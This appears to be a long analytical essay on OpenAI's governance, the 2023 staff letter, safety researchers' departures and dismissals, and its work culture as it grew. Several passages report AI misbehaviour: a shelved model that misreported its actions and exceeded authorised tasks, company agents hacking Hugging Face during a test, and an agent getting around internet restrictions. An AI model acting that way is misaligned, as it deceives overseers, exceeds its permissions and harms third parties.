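Threatening to resign is usually risky, but Microsoft's offer removed much of the risk. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes Microsoft and the software company Salesforce competing for OpenAI's staff, and Salesforce's chief executive publicly offered to match researchers' salaries. Employees who signed could expect to find work quickly if they had to leave.

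Senior executives also signed the letter, and Sun Journal names Murati and Lightcap among them. Employees who protest normally have to worry about what their managers will think, but here most of the managers wanted them to sign. Those who refused would have the most to fear if Altman came back.

Signing was also highly visible. Murati and several other employees wrote on X that "OpenAI is nothing without its people", according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, and many colleagues repeated the phrase. About 65% of the staff had signed by the time the letter became public, so anyone who would sign once half the company had, a threshold in Granovetter's sense, could do so straight away. Of the roughly 270 people who hadn't yet signed, about 90% did so by the end of the day. Some had probably been waiting for colleagues to sign, but some may have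 been asleep.

Some of the late signatories may have felt they had little choice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who didn't sign, later said there had been pressure to sign. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. She isn't a neutral witness, since she had voted to dismiss him and lost her board seat as a result, but her account is consistent with Aschenbrenner's. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup". This testimony is second-hand and doesn't show how many people the calls persuaded.

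Employees also had money at stake. A planned sale of staff shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, was in doubt without Altman.

### What safety-focused staff did

Toner testified in May 2026 that Altman's dismissal had no single cause, and described a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to Fortune (2026). The dismissal wasn't simply an attempt by safety-focused staff to slow the company down. An employee could worry a great deal about AI safety and still think the board had made a mistake, or had handled the dismissal so badly that its members should resign.

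No public list shows how each safety team responded, but only 23 employees did not sign. Even if all 23 had belonged to a group of 50 safety-focused employees, the other 27 in that group would have signed. Most of OpenAI's safety-focused staff therefore probably signed, unless there were very few of them.

It is hard to infer employees' opinions from who signed the letter. Aschenbrenner, for example, refused to sign even though he agreed with its central demand, that the directors resign. He objected that the letter didn't require their successors to be independent. McKay's account of the demands does include independent directors, so Aschenbrenner may have thought the wording was too weak.

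Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had helped lead the effort to remove Altman, but on Monday he publicly apologised and signed the letter. Staff had pressed him to change his mind all weekend, according to The Irish Times. His testimony in 2026 makes it clear that he hadn't suddenly come to trust Altman. He said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty, The Star reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an earlier deposition, he had said the resulting document was 52 pages long. He also testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can.

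Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati also signed, though she had told directors about her doubts over Altman's leadership. Sutskever said the two of them had discussed removing him "for a long time". At least two of the 747 signatories had therefore helped build the case against Altman, whose return they were demanding. Others may also have signed because they thought the alternative was worse, but the number can't be determined from the letter.

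Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She left about a year after the crisis, after OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team. She was one of several safety staff who left in 2024.

Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Campbell all gave their evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Some of them had their own conduct to defend. The jury decided on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't settle whether the directors had been right about Altman.

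### Why the board gave way

On Monday night the remaining directors were still prepared to find out whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times. Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal that met the staff's main demand, and Altman was back in charge by Wednesday 22 November, five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, although the staff had wanted him removed, and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman didn't get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation.

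The directors gave way within two days of the letter, which could be evidence that staff had real power. They had the legal right to choose the chief executive, and they had resisted the executives and Altman's other supporters all weekend. The board had replaced the chief executive twice that weekend, but it could not have replaced 97% of the staff in time to keep the company running. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

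Others were pressing the board at the same time. Venture capital investors were considering legal action. Some were also considering writing down their holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the directors, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. According to California Insider, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he had offered jobs to departing staff to prevent OpenAI from collapsing. A collapse would have put Microsoft's own investment at risk.

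Microsoft's offer may have influenced the directors as well as the employees. If the directors believed that closing OpenAI could be consistent with its mission, the threat of mass resignation wouldn't necessarily have swayed them. But most of the researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the non-profit board had no authority. By refusing the employees' demands, the directors would have lost control of the technology without stopping its development.

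These circumstances support a more sceptical view, that employees can act in such numbers only when their leaders and their financial interests both favour it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that the staff, whose shares could be worth millions, preferred to work at a conventional start-up. That probably describes some of them, but it doesn't fit Sutskever well. It can't be tested on the rest, because loyalty to Altman, fear for the company and concern for the value of their shares were all reasons to sign.

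The letter shows that staff could act together when executives supported them, another employer promised them jobs and investors wanted the same result. The sceptical view that they could act only under such conditions is plausible, but the letter doesn't show which of the conditions they needed. Staff were trying to bring the chief executive back, so finding out would require a dispute in which a large part of the workforce opposed the chief executive.

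The employees also gained no lasting authority, since the settlement gave them no board seat and no vote on who the directors would be. To overrule the board again, they would have to organise another threat to leave, possibly without the chief executive's support.

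## Safety staff who left OpenAI, and the authority of those who stayed

OpenAI's employees won the return of their chief executive in November 2023, but within a year many of the company's best-known safety researchers had left. An earlier group had left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic, and in 2026 several more safety leaders resigned or lost their jobs. Safety-focused staff could have lost influence because new colleagues outnumbered them, because they lost arguments with the leadership, or because they chose to leave. The mix of causes varied between episodes.

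### The founders of Anthropic

At the end of December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. The colleagues who founded Anthropic with him included Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy; Jack Clark, the policy director; Tom Brown, who led the engineering of the language model GPT-3; and Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks. Others followed in early 2021. Press accounts of the total range from about ten to about fifteen people.

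Press reports put OpenAI's headcount at about 120 in early 2020, and it may have reached 150 by December. Anthropic's seven founders would have been about 5% of a staff of 150, and 15 people leaving would have been about 13% of a staff of 120. No reliable count of the safety teams exists for that date, so the departing group's share of the safety work is unknown, but it was almost certainly larger than its share of the staff, given the jobs its members held. Paul Christiano, who led a team working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), left in the same months to start a non-profit.

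OpenAI said at the time that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project with less product development and more research, and that it supported them. In later interviews, Amodei has said that the group wanted to build larger models but thought safety needed more attention as they did so. He decided it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and he denies that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason he left. He now runs a competitor marketed partly on safety, so he has an interest in this account, but OpenAI's statement doesn't contradict it.

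Amodei and his colleagues had failed to persuade the people in charge at OpenAI, and they chose to leave rather than keep trying. Being outnumbered explains little about their departure, since OpenAI was small and Amodei ran its research. OpenAI soon replaced some of the lost expertise when Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead alignment research.

### A fifth of the computing power

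In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Leike and Sutskever. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The size of the team is unclear.

The promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, not a fifth of whatever OpenAI might acquire later. If the company tripled its total, that amount would make up less than 7% of it. Even if OpenAI kept the promise, growth could therefore shrink the team's share of computing power, much as it shrinks a group's share of the headcount.

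OpenAI apparently didn't keep its promise of computing power for the Superalignment team. In May 2024, people familiar with the team told reporters that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would show whether it kept the promise. Growth may have contributed, since a company with more products and customers has more uses for the same chips, but the leadership decided who got them.

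Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever announced his departure that month after almost a decade at the company, and that Leike announced his immediately afterwards. Leike said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, but some remaining members moved to teams where they could do similar work.

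Both men chose to leave, but Leike's account suggests that he resigned after losing a dispute. Sutskever's case is less clear, but his standing as a co-founder and chief scientist had never depended on how many employees agreed with him.

### Fourteen researchers out of thirty

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That is a drop of nearly half, although Obsolete's *End of an Era* later gave it as "more than half". The estimate covers people concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful AI, but not those working on the safety of existing products.

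Kokotajlo's figure is plausible, although he was a critic of the company and relied on his own knowledge of who worked there. Goldman names ten people who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and another co-founder, John Schulman. Kokotajlo himself, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly dismissed for leaking, bring the total to 13. OpenAI's retention figures imply attrition of about 18% a year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, whereas this group lost 14 in a matter of months.

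OpenAI's headcount was rising at the same time. Thirty people were 3.9% of its 770 employees in late 2023, and 16 would be 0.9% of the 1,700 that Obsolete reports for October 2024.

| | 770 employees | 1,700 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 30 AGI safety staff | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| 16 AGI safety staff | 2.1% | 0.9% |

Growth alone would have cut the group's share to 1.8%, and departures alone would have cut it to 2.1%, so the two contributed about equally to the decline. The dates don't match exactly, and OpenAI may have hired some AGI safety researchers whom Kokotajlo didn't count, but modest corrections wouldn't change that comparison much.

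The table also shows that AGI safety researchers were a small minority before the departures. Even if all 30 had been there in early 2023, when OpenAI had 375 employees, they would have made up 8% of the staff. Their numbers can't have given them much influence. It probably came from senior allies such as Sutskever, and from colleagues who weren't safety researchers but took their arguments seriously.

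Kokotajlo's explanation includes all three causes. He said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". He also blamed the leadership. He said the removal of three safety-focused directors after the 2023 crisis had "sealed the deal", and that Altman and Brockman seemed to have been consolidating power since. But he thought the majority mattered too, because its opinions shaped what people at the company considered reasonable. He added that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research the company would publish. This is some of the better evidence that growth in other departments weakened safety researchers, although it comes from one person, who couldn't speak for everyone who left.

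An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and considered rigorous debate about the risks crucial. As quoted by Goldman, the spokesperson didn't address Kokotajlo's numbers. OpenAI had set up a safety and security committee in May, and in August it gave a board seat to Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security. Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought the concern about AGI was overblown. On their view, moving people from AGI safety to the safety of current products might be a better use of them.

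Murati resigned as chief technology officer in September 2024. She had often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, according to Fortune (2024). When she left, the safety researchers lost someone senior who heard both sides, although there is no record of how often she decided in their favour.

### What happened to the safety teams

In October 2024, Miles Brundage resigned as head of AGI Readiness, a team that studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. He had been one of the first to sign the letter calling for Altman's return. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its staff to other teams. It did much the same with another team in early 2026. That summer, the *Financial Times* reported a third case, which OpenAI disputes.

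| Team | Known size | What happened to the team | What happened to its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Unclear | Dissolved in May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike resigned |
| AGI Readiness | Not known | Disbanded in October 2024 | Brundage resigned |
| Mission Alignment | 7 | Disbanded in early 2026 | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist, then resigned in July |
| Preparedness | Not known | Disputed: reportedly disbanded in July 2026 | Separate leaders for each type of risk |

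OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was supposed to promote the company's stated aim of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven members moved to other teams. They were less than 0.2% of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees in January 2026, so the effect on the number of people working on safety was negligible. But the company no longer had a team whose leader could speak up for the mission as his main job. Achiam, who had led the team, kept a senior title for a few months and resigned days before the head of safety's exit became public, according to Gizmodo.

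The Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain the danger. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that both accounts describe the same new arrangement, with separate leaders for subjects such as biological and cyber risks. The dispute is mostly about whether this still counts as a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but someone who had an overview of every risk may now be responsible for just one.

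A company's leaders can decide to close a team for reasons unrelated to growth. But a growing company reorganises more often, and it may have good reasons to place safety researchers with the people who train the models. Those researchers can find problems earlier, but their managers are judged on whether the models ship.

### Who runs safety in 2026

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. He left in July 2026, when OpenAI reorganised its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. The reorganisation was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

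Other departures followed in quick succession. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year in the job. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy also left around then. One of its unnamed sources described the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, and another said that Brockman was becoming more involved at every level. The departures look more like founders reshaping the management before a stock-market flotation than a campaign against safety staff, though they still left OpenAI with fewer safety leaders who had known the company before ChatGPT.

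There is no public count of OpenAI's current safety staff, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has replaced the people who left in 2024. AGI safety researchers would have to number about 175 to make up the same share of its 4,500 employees as in late 2023, and 42 to make up the much smaller share left after the 2024 departures. OpenAI may have either number, or more, since it has kept recruiting in the field.

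### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on monitoring its models. Korbak and Balesni joined after leading a 2025 paper, so they weren't early employees. Current AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can read this text for signs that a model is about to misbehave. The paper argued that companies should preserve that ability.

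Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how Balesni tried to turn the idea into policy during the summer. He posted an outside researcher's proposal in an internal channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August he and others had written their own version, asking companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

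This is remarkable access for a fairly new employee of a company with thousands of staff, and it counts against the idea that management layers stop objections from reaching the top. Employees could also criticize the company openly. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak had said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

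Korbak also worked on the aftermath of a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI allowed an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and made Korbak the main technical contact. He worried that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Glaese wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. METR carried out a limited inquiry.

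OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It had been investigating a leak about the design of its models. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders, and Balesni and Korbak believe they were really fired for their safety work. According to Korbak's post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints OpenAI's full public statement, which refers to a further "significant breach of trust" but doesn't say what it was.

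An employer can have legal or security reasons for saying little about a leak, so the missing details don't show that the researchers are right. They lost their jobs either after a dispute with the leadership, as they say, or for breaking OpenAI's rules, as the company says. They didn't choose to leave, and neither account suggests that newer colleagues had outvoted or ignored them.

The effect on other staff may matter more than the loss of three people. Korbak said colleagues were telling him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. The three wrote in their letter to the company, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, that the "norms inside OpenAI are shifting". They are not neutral observers, but such fear could spread even if the dismissals were justified, because the remaining staff don't know exactly what their colleagues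 did wrong.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

The best evidence that OpenAI's safety staff still have authority comes from only days before the dismissals. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the company confirmed it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October.

Internal tests had found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. Rai (2026) explains in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some of them the model didn't accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking first. This result was embarrassing because OpenAI had presented staying within authorised limits as a strength of the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

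Jain, by then OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, saying that there was always a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. The tests also showed that the model had improved on an earlier tendency to be lazy, and OpenAI planned to keep the underlying system for further training.

Shelving the model had a commercial cost. It was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the announcement came just before the company's annual developer conference. Anthropic launched a new model the same day. By then, OpenAI had several times as many employees as in 2023, and AGI safety researchers were probably a smaller share of them. If safety staff's influence depended mainly on their share of the headcount, a decision like this should have become less likely.

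It isn't clear, however, whether safety staff overruled anyone. Public accounts don't say who made the decision, or whether any senior executive wanted to go ahead. Altman had called for slower AI development earlier that month, so he may have needed little persuading. Even a company with no interest in catastrophic risks might have held back the model, because customers won't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

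OpenAI was under intense outside pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents due that week and a motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Training of the company's most advanced models was already on hold after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Releasing a model that had just failed tests for exceeding its authority would have been very hard to defend.

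But pressure alone can't explain the decision, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, when the attack on Hugging Face was already public. The main difference between the two cases seems to have been the test results. Outside scrutiny probably made bad results harder to ignore, but without the tests OpenAI might not have had any bad results to consider. It is unknown whether the same results would have stopped a release if OpenAI had been under less scrutiny.

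### Written rules in place of personal standing

In 2023, Sutskever was probably the most influential safety advocate at OpenAI. By 2026, the head of safety systems had much of that role. An advantage of such a post is that it remains when its holder leaves. Heidecke's departure became public in July, and about eleven weeks later his successor was explaining why OpenAI had held back a major model. By contrast, Sutskever and Leike's team was gone within days of their departure.

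The head of safety has less independence than Sutskever had. Sutskever sat on the board and could vote to remove the chief executive, while Jain's position depends on more senior executives. The head of safety can also act against other safety staff. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him.

OpenAI also has a written Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards they require. But the leadership can change it, and in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tests for under the framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with such misuse through the terms of service, partly because the risk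 is hard to measure before release. The revised framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, which gives safety staff less to rely on than fixed requirements would.

It is also unclear whether a fixed threshold stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain described a trade-off, which suggests that someone weighed the test results against the model's benefits. The safety and security committee could have been involved, since OpenAI gave it the power in September 2024 to delay releases, but public accounts credit the internal tests and don't mention the committee. Formal roles and testing now do part of what early hires once did through personal standing, but the leadership still decides how much of the final decision belongs to safety staff.

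Outside assessors might make that authority easier to check. After Altman promised them "employee-like access", OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that staff from four organisations would examine its safety work from inside the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to staff who weren't on its approved list. If an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive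 conversation.

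## Working norms at OpenAI as it passed 1,000 and then 4,500 staff

OpenAI's outside assessors can't read its internal messages, and nobody has published a survey of its staff, so outsiders depend on the few employees who have described daily work there. The most detailed account is *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) by Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer who had earlier founded the company Segment. He joined OpenAI in May 2024 and published the account three weeks after leaving. The company had a little over 1,000 people when he arrived. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he was in the top 30% by length of service.

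He had no obvious grievance against OpenAI, but he wrote that he might return one day, which gave him some reason to describe it kindly. He spent his last months there on an important product launch, and he joined too late to see its early years himself.

### Norms of the early laboratory

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Small research teams did most of the work, and the company had nothing to sell. As late as spring 2019, Altman told an audience that it had never made any revenue and had "no current plans to make revenue", as Merchant recounts in an essay for the AI Now Institute.

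OpenAI set out its principles in a 2018 charter. It promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. OpenAI published most of its research at the time, but said it expected to publish less in future for reasons of safety and security.

The founders had discussed sharing less of their work even earlier. In an email from early 2016, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Some early employees may therefore have joined because of a norm that the founders already expected to drop.

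OpenAI also became secretive well before it became large. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for months. In March 2023 it left the size and design of GPT-4 out of its report on the model, citing competition as well as safety. It had 375 employees at the start of that year. Later growth can't have started the secrecy, though it may have made it stricter.

### Initiative from below

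Soon after he joined, French-Owen asked about the plan for the next quarter, and colleagues told him there wasn't one, though one existed by the time he left. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and other people joined if the work looked promising. Three or four prototypes of the programming tool Codex were circulating before the company decided to launch one. About 17 people then built the product in seven weeks. When they needed experienced engineers from the ChatGPT team, two arrived the next day.

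Staff communicated almost entirely on the messaging service Slack, and French-Owen received about ten emails in his time at the company. Altman, Brockman and other executives regularly joined the discussions. An engineer in a company of 3,000 could therefore still message the chief executive without going through several managers, though he might not act on it.

Growth caused practical problems. French-Owen wrote that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including internal communication, reporting lines and hiring. Teams duplicated each other's software, and he saw about half a dozen libraries for tasks such as managing queues. Automated tests failed often and could take half an hour to run. These are the clearest effects of size in his account, because he saw them directly and identifying them doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives.

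Fidji Simo, a much more senior employee who ran OpenAI's products, also described a company that takes its direction from researchers. In *Joining OpenAI at 10*, an essay marking the company's tenth anniversary in December 2025, she wrote that OpenAI didn't follow the usual cycle of product planning, because a researcher's idea might change the company's direction at any time. She admitted that this was hard for her because she used to love planning. An executive's anniversary essay is partly publicity, but hers agrees with what French-Owen wrote after he had left.

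French-Owen observed that researchers tended to choose problems that intrigued them, and that work they considered boring or already solved probably wouldn't get done. This freedom doesn't necessarily help safety work. Some safety work, such as repeating the same tests on every new model, is boring, so somebody may have to assign it.

Researchers could start projects and build prototypes without permission, but chips were limited, so a large experiment or a popular product needed an allocation from the leadership. According to French-Owen, almost every other expense was trivial compared with chips, and the computing power for one niche feature of Codex cost as much as Segment's entire infrastructure. The Superalignment team had already run into the limit on chips.

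### Who gets to know what

OpenAI was fairly informal, but it controlled some information tightly. French-Owen couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. The company had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and it guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. Yet he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it to its staff.

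He blamed the secrecy on outside scrutiny. Reporters and competitors wanted to know what OpenAI was doing, and some people ran Twitter bots that looked for signs of upcoming features. OpenAI's size probably made leaks more likely. Suppose each person who can read a document has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it. With 100 readers, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, but with 3,000 readers it is about 95%. A company that could once share its plans with all its employees may have to restrict access as it grows, even if the new employees are as trustworthy as the old ones.

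French-Owen was a recent recruit, so his account doesn't show whether people who had been at OpenAI since 2020 still heard about decisions before everyone else.

### Disputes over publication

French-Owen also wrote that OpenAI didn't publish most of its safety work, and that it "really should do more to get it out there". He didn't say that anyone had forbidden publication, and researchers who are busy protecting a product may not have time to write a paper.

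Other former employees did complain of restrictions. Miles Brundage, who had led the AGI Readiness team, said when he resigned in October 2024 that he expected his research to be "more impactful externally", according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a post on a personal blog. He wrote in his farewell essay that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he couldn't write about everything he thought important. He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped write OpenAI's, but he had come to find them too strict.

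In December 2025, WIRED cited four unnamed people who said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had widened the scope of that research. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that a company that releases AI should build solutions to the problems as well as publish research about them.

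Growth could have contributed to both disputes. A small laboratory employs few people to protect its reputation, whereas a large company has lawyers, lobbyists and press officers who may each want to see a draft. Kokotajlo made a similar complaint about communications and lobbying staff. But commercial interest would be enough to explain the reported reluctance over economics, since a company of any size that sells AI to employers has a reason to avoid headlines about lost jobs.

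OpenAI still publishes research, but it now decides case by case what to publish, whereas it once published most things by default. In her essay, Simo mentions a newly published safety technique called confessions, which trains a model to admit when it has broken its instructions.

### Safety work for a product with millions of users

French-Owen thought people who read the company's critics would be surprised by how many of its employees worked on safety. Most of this work concerned what he called practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, help with biological weapons, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text to hijack the model reading it. He stressed that some people, though fewer, studied theoretical risks, such as AI systems that seek power or rapidly improve themselves, but said this was "not the focus".

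The number of users probably explains this better than the number of employees. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users to protect from self-harm, a problem that a research laboratory without a product doesn't face. Even if every early safety researcher had stayed, OpenAI would have had to hire many people to deal with such problems. The change still matters to someone who joined to study long-term dangers, because "safety" now also covers a lot of other work.

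His distinction also became outdated quickly. A year after he wrote, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes was no longer purely theoretical.

### A separate organisation for products

Fortune (2024) reported that the people OpenAI hired after ChatGPT's release often came from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier employees came mostly from AI research or the safety community. In May 2025, OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, to lead a new Applications division containing all its products and business operations (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*).

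A company with thousands of employees has to divide its work, so the new division was partly a consequence of growth. It could have protected researchers by making others responsible for sales targets, but also left them with less say over what the company sold. Simo described her aim as building the best product company in the world "without ever risking what makes that lab special". She wrote that staff often debated whether even a successful product would distract from the goal of AGI.

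Simo also wrote that safety was "everyone's job" at OpenAI, and contrasted this with companies where a separate team checks a product just before launch. Sharing responsibility this way may help catch problems earlier, but it can also leave nobody with clear authority to say no.

French-Owen wrote that the longer people had worked at OpenAI, the more they tended to see it as a research laboratory or a "non-profit for good". This is only weak evidence that later recruits had different motives, because more of them worked in sales or product, and French-Owen was reporting an impression rather than a count.

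He also thought that about 70% of the drama around departing leaders arose because nearly all of them were doing drastically different jobs from two or three years before. If so, growth contributed to departures even where nobody had lost an argument. The percentage is a guess, though, and the explanation doesn't fit well with safety leaders such as Leike, who gave disagreement as his reason.

### "Code red" and "side quests"

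Jacobs notes that in December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and urged employees to focus on the company's core products. Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks earlier. According to press accounts of his memo, Altman postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that more people could improve ChatGPT. Simo's essay about researchers following their interests appeared about ten days later.

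In March 2026, Simo told staff that the company would focus on its core business and not be "distracted by side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). She wanted them to make ChatGPT and Codex more useful for office work and programming. (At the start of April she announced that OpenAI was buying a talk show.)

The instruction affected Sora, the company's video generator. In December, Simo had cited it as an example of research leading to a product, since it began as an attempt to teach AI about physics. In March, OpenAI moved computing power from Sora to Codex, and it later wound down the app. It also dropped a planned social network, which Altman and Brockman discussed in an interview with Core Memory, and shelved its web browser, Atlas.

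The main reason was competition for business customers. Data from the payments company Ramp suggested that firms buying AI for the first time were choosing Anthropic three times as often as OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesman said it was "insane" to infer market share from such data, because large customers don't pay by Ramp card. But OpenAI was already shifting toward business customers, which it expected to provide about half its revenue by the end of 2026, up from about 40% in March. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* describes OpenAI's alliance with consulting firms such as McKinsey to sell Frontier, its system for running AI agents inside other companies.

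Both orders came when a competitor was gaining ground. Headcount alone explains them poorly, because OpenAI planned to hire thousands more people at the time, and a larger workforce can run more projects. Growth may still have made the orders more necessary, since 4,500 people who can start things without permission will start many more side projects than 375 people would.

### What OpenAI's leaders said in 2026

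Altman blamed bad decisions when Heath interviewed OpenAI's leaders in August 2026 for TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) quotes him from that interview: "We clearly had some missteps as a company." He said OpenAI had fallen behind in product direction and in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. By then Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI.

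Brockman had given a more technical reason in the spring. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models had proved capable of leading all the way to AGI, so it made sense to concentrate on them.

Neither man is a neutral judge of OpenAI's culture. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would rather hear about corrected mistakes than about an organisation that had become too big to manage. Still, their account fits both the timing of the changes and the revenue figures. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) cites TIME's finding that business customers brought in more revenue than consumers for the first time in July.

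Altman also told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". OpenAI had taken some action consistent with this by pausing a major training run after the attack on Hugging Face, though the attack would have pushed any management to slow down.

### More staff, fewer people in charge

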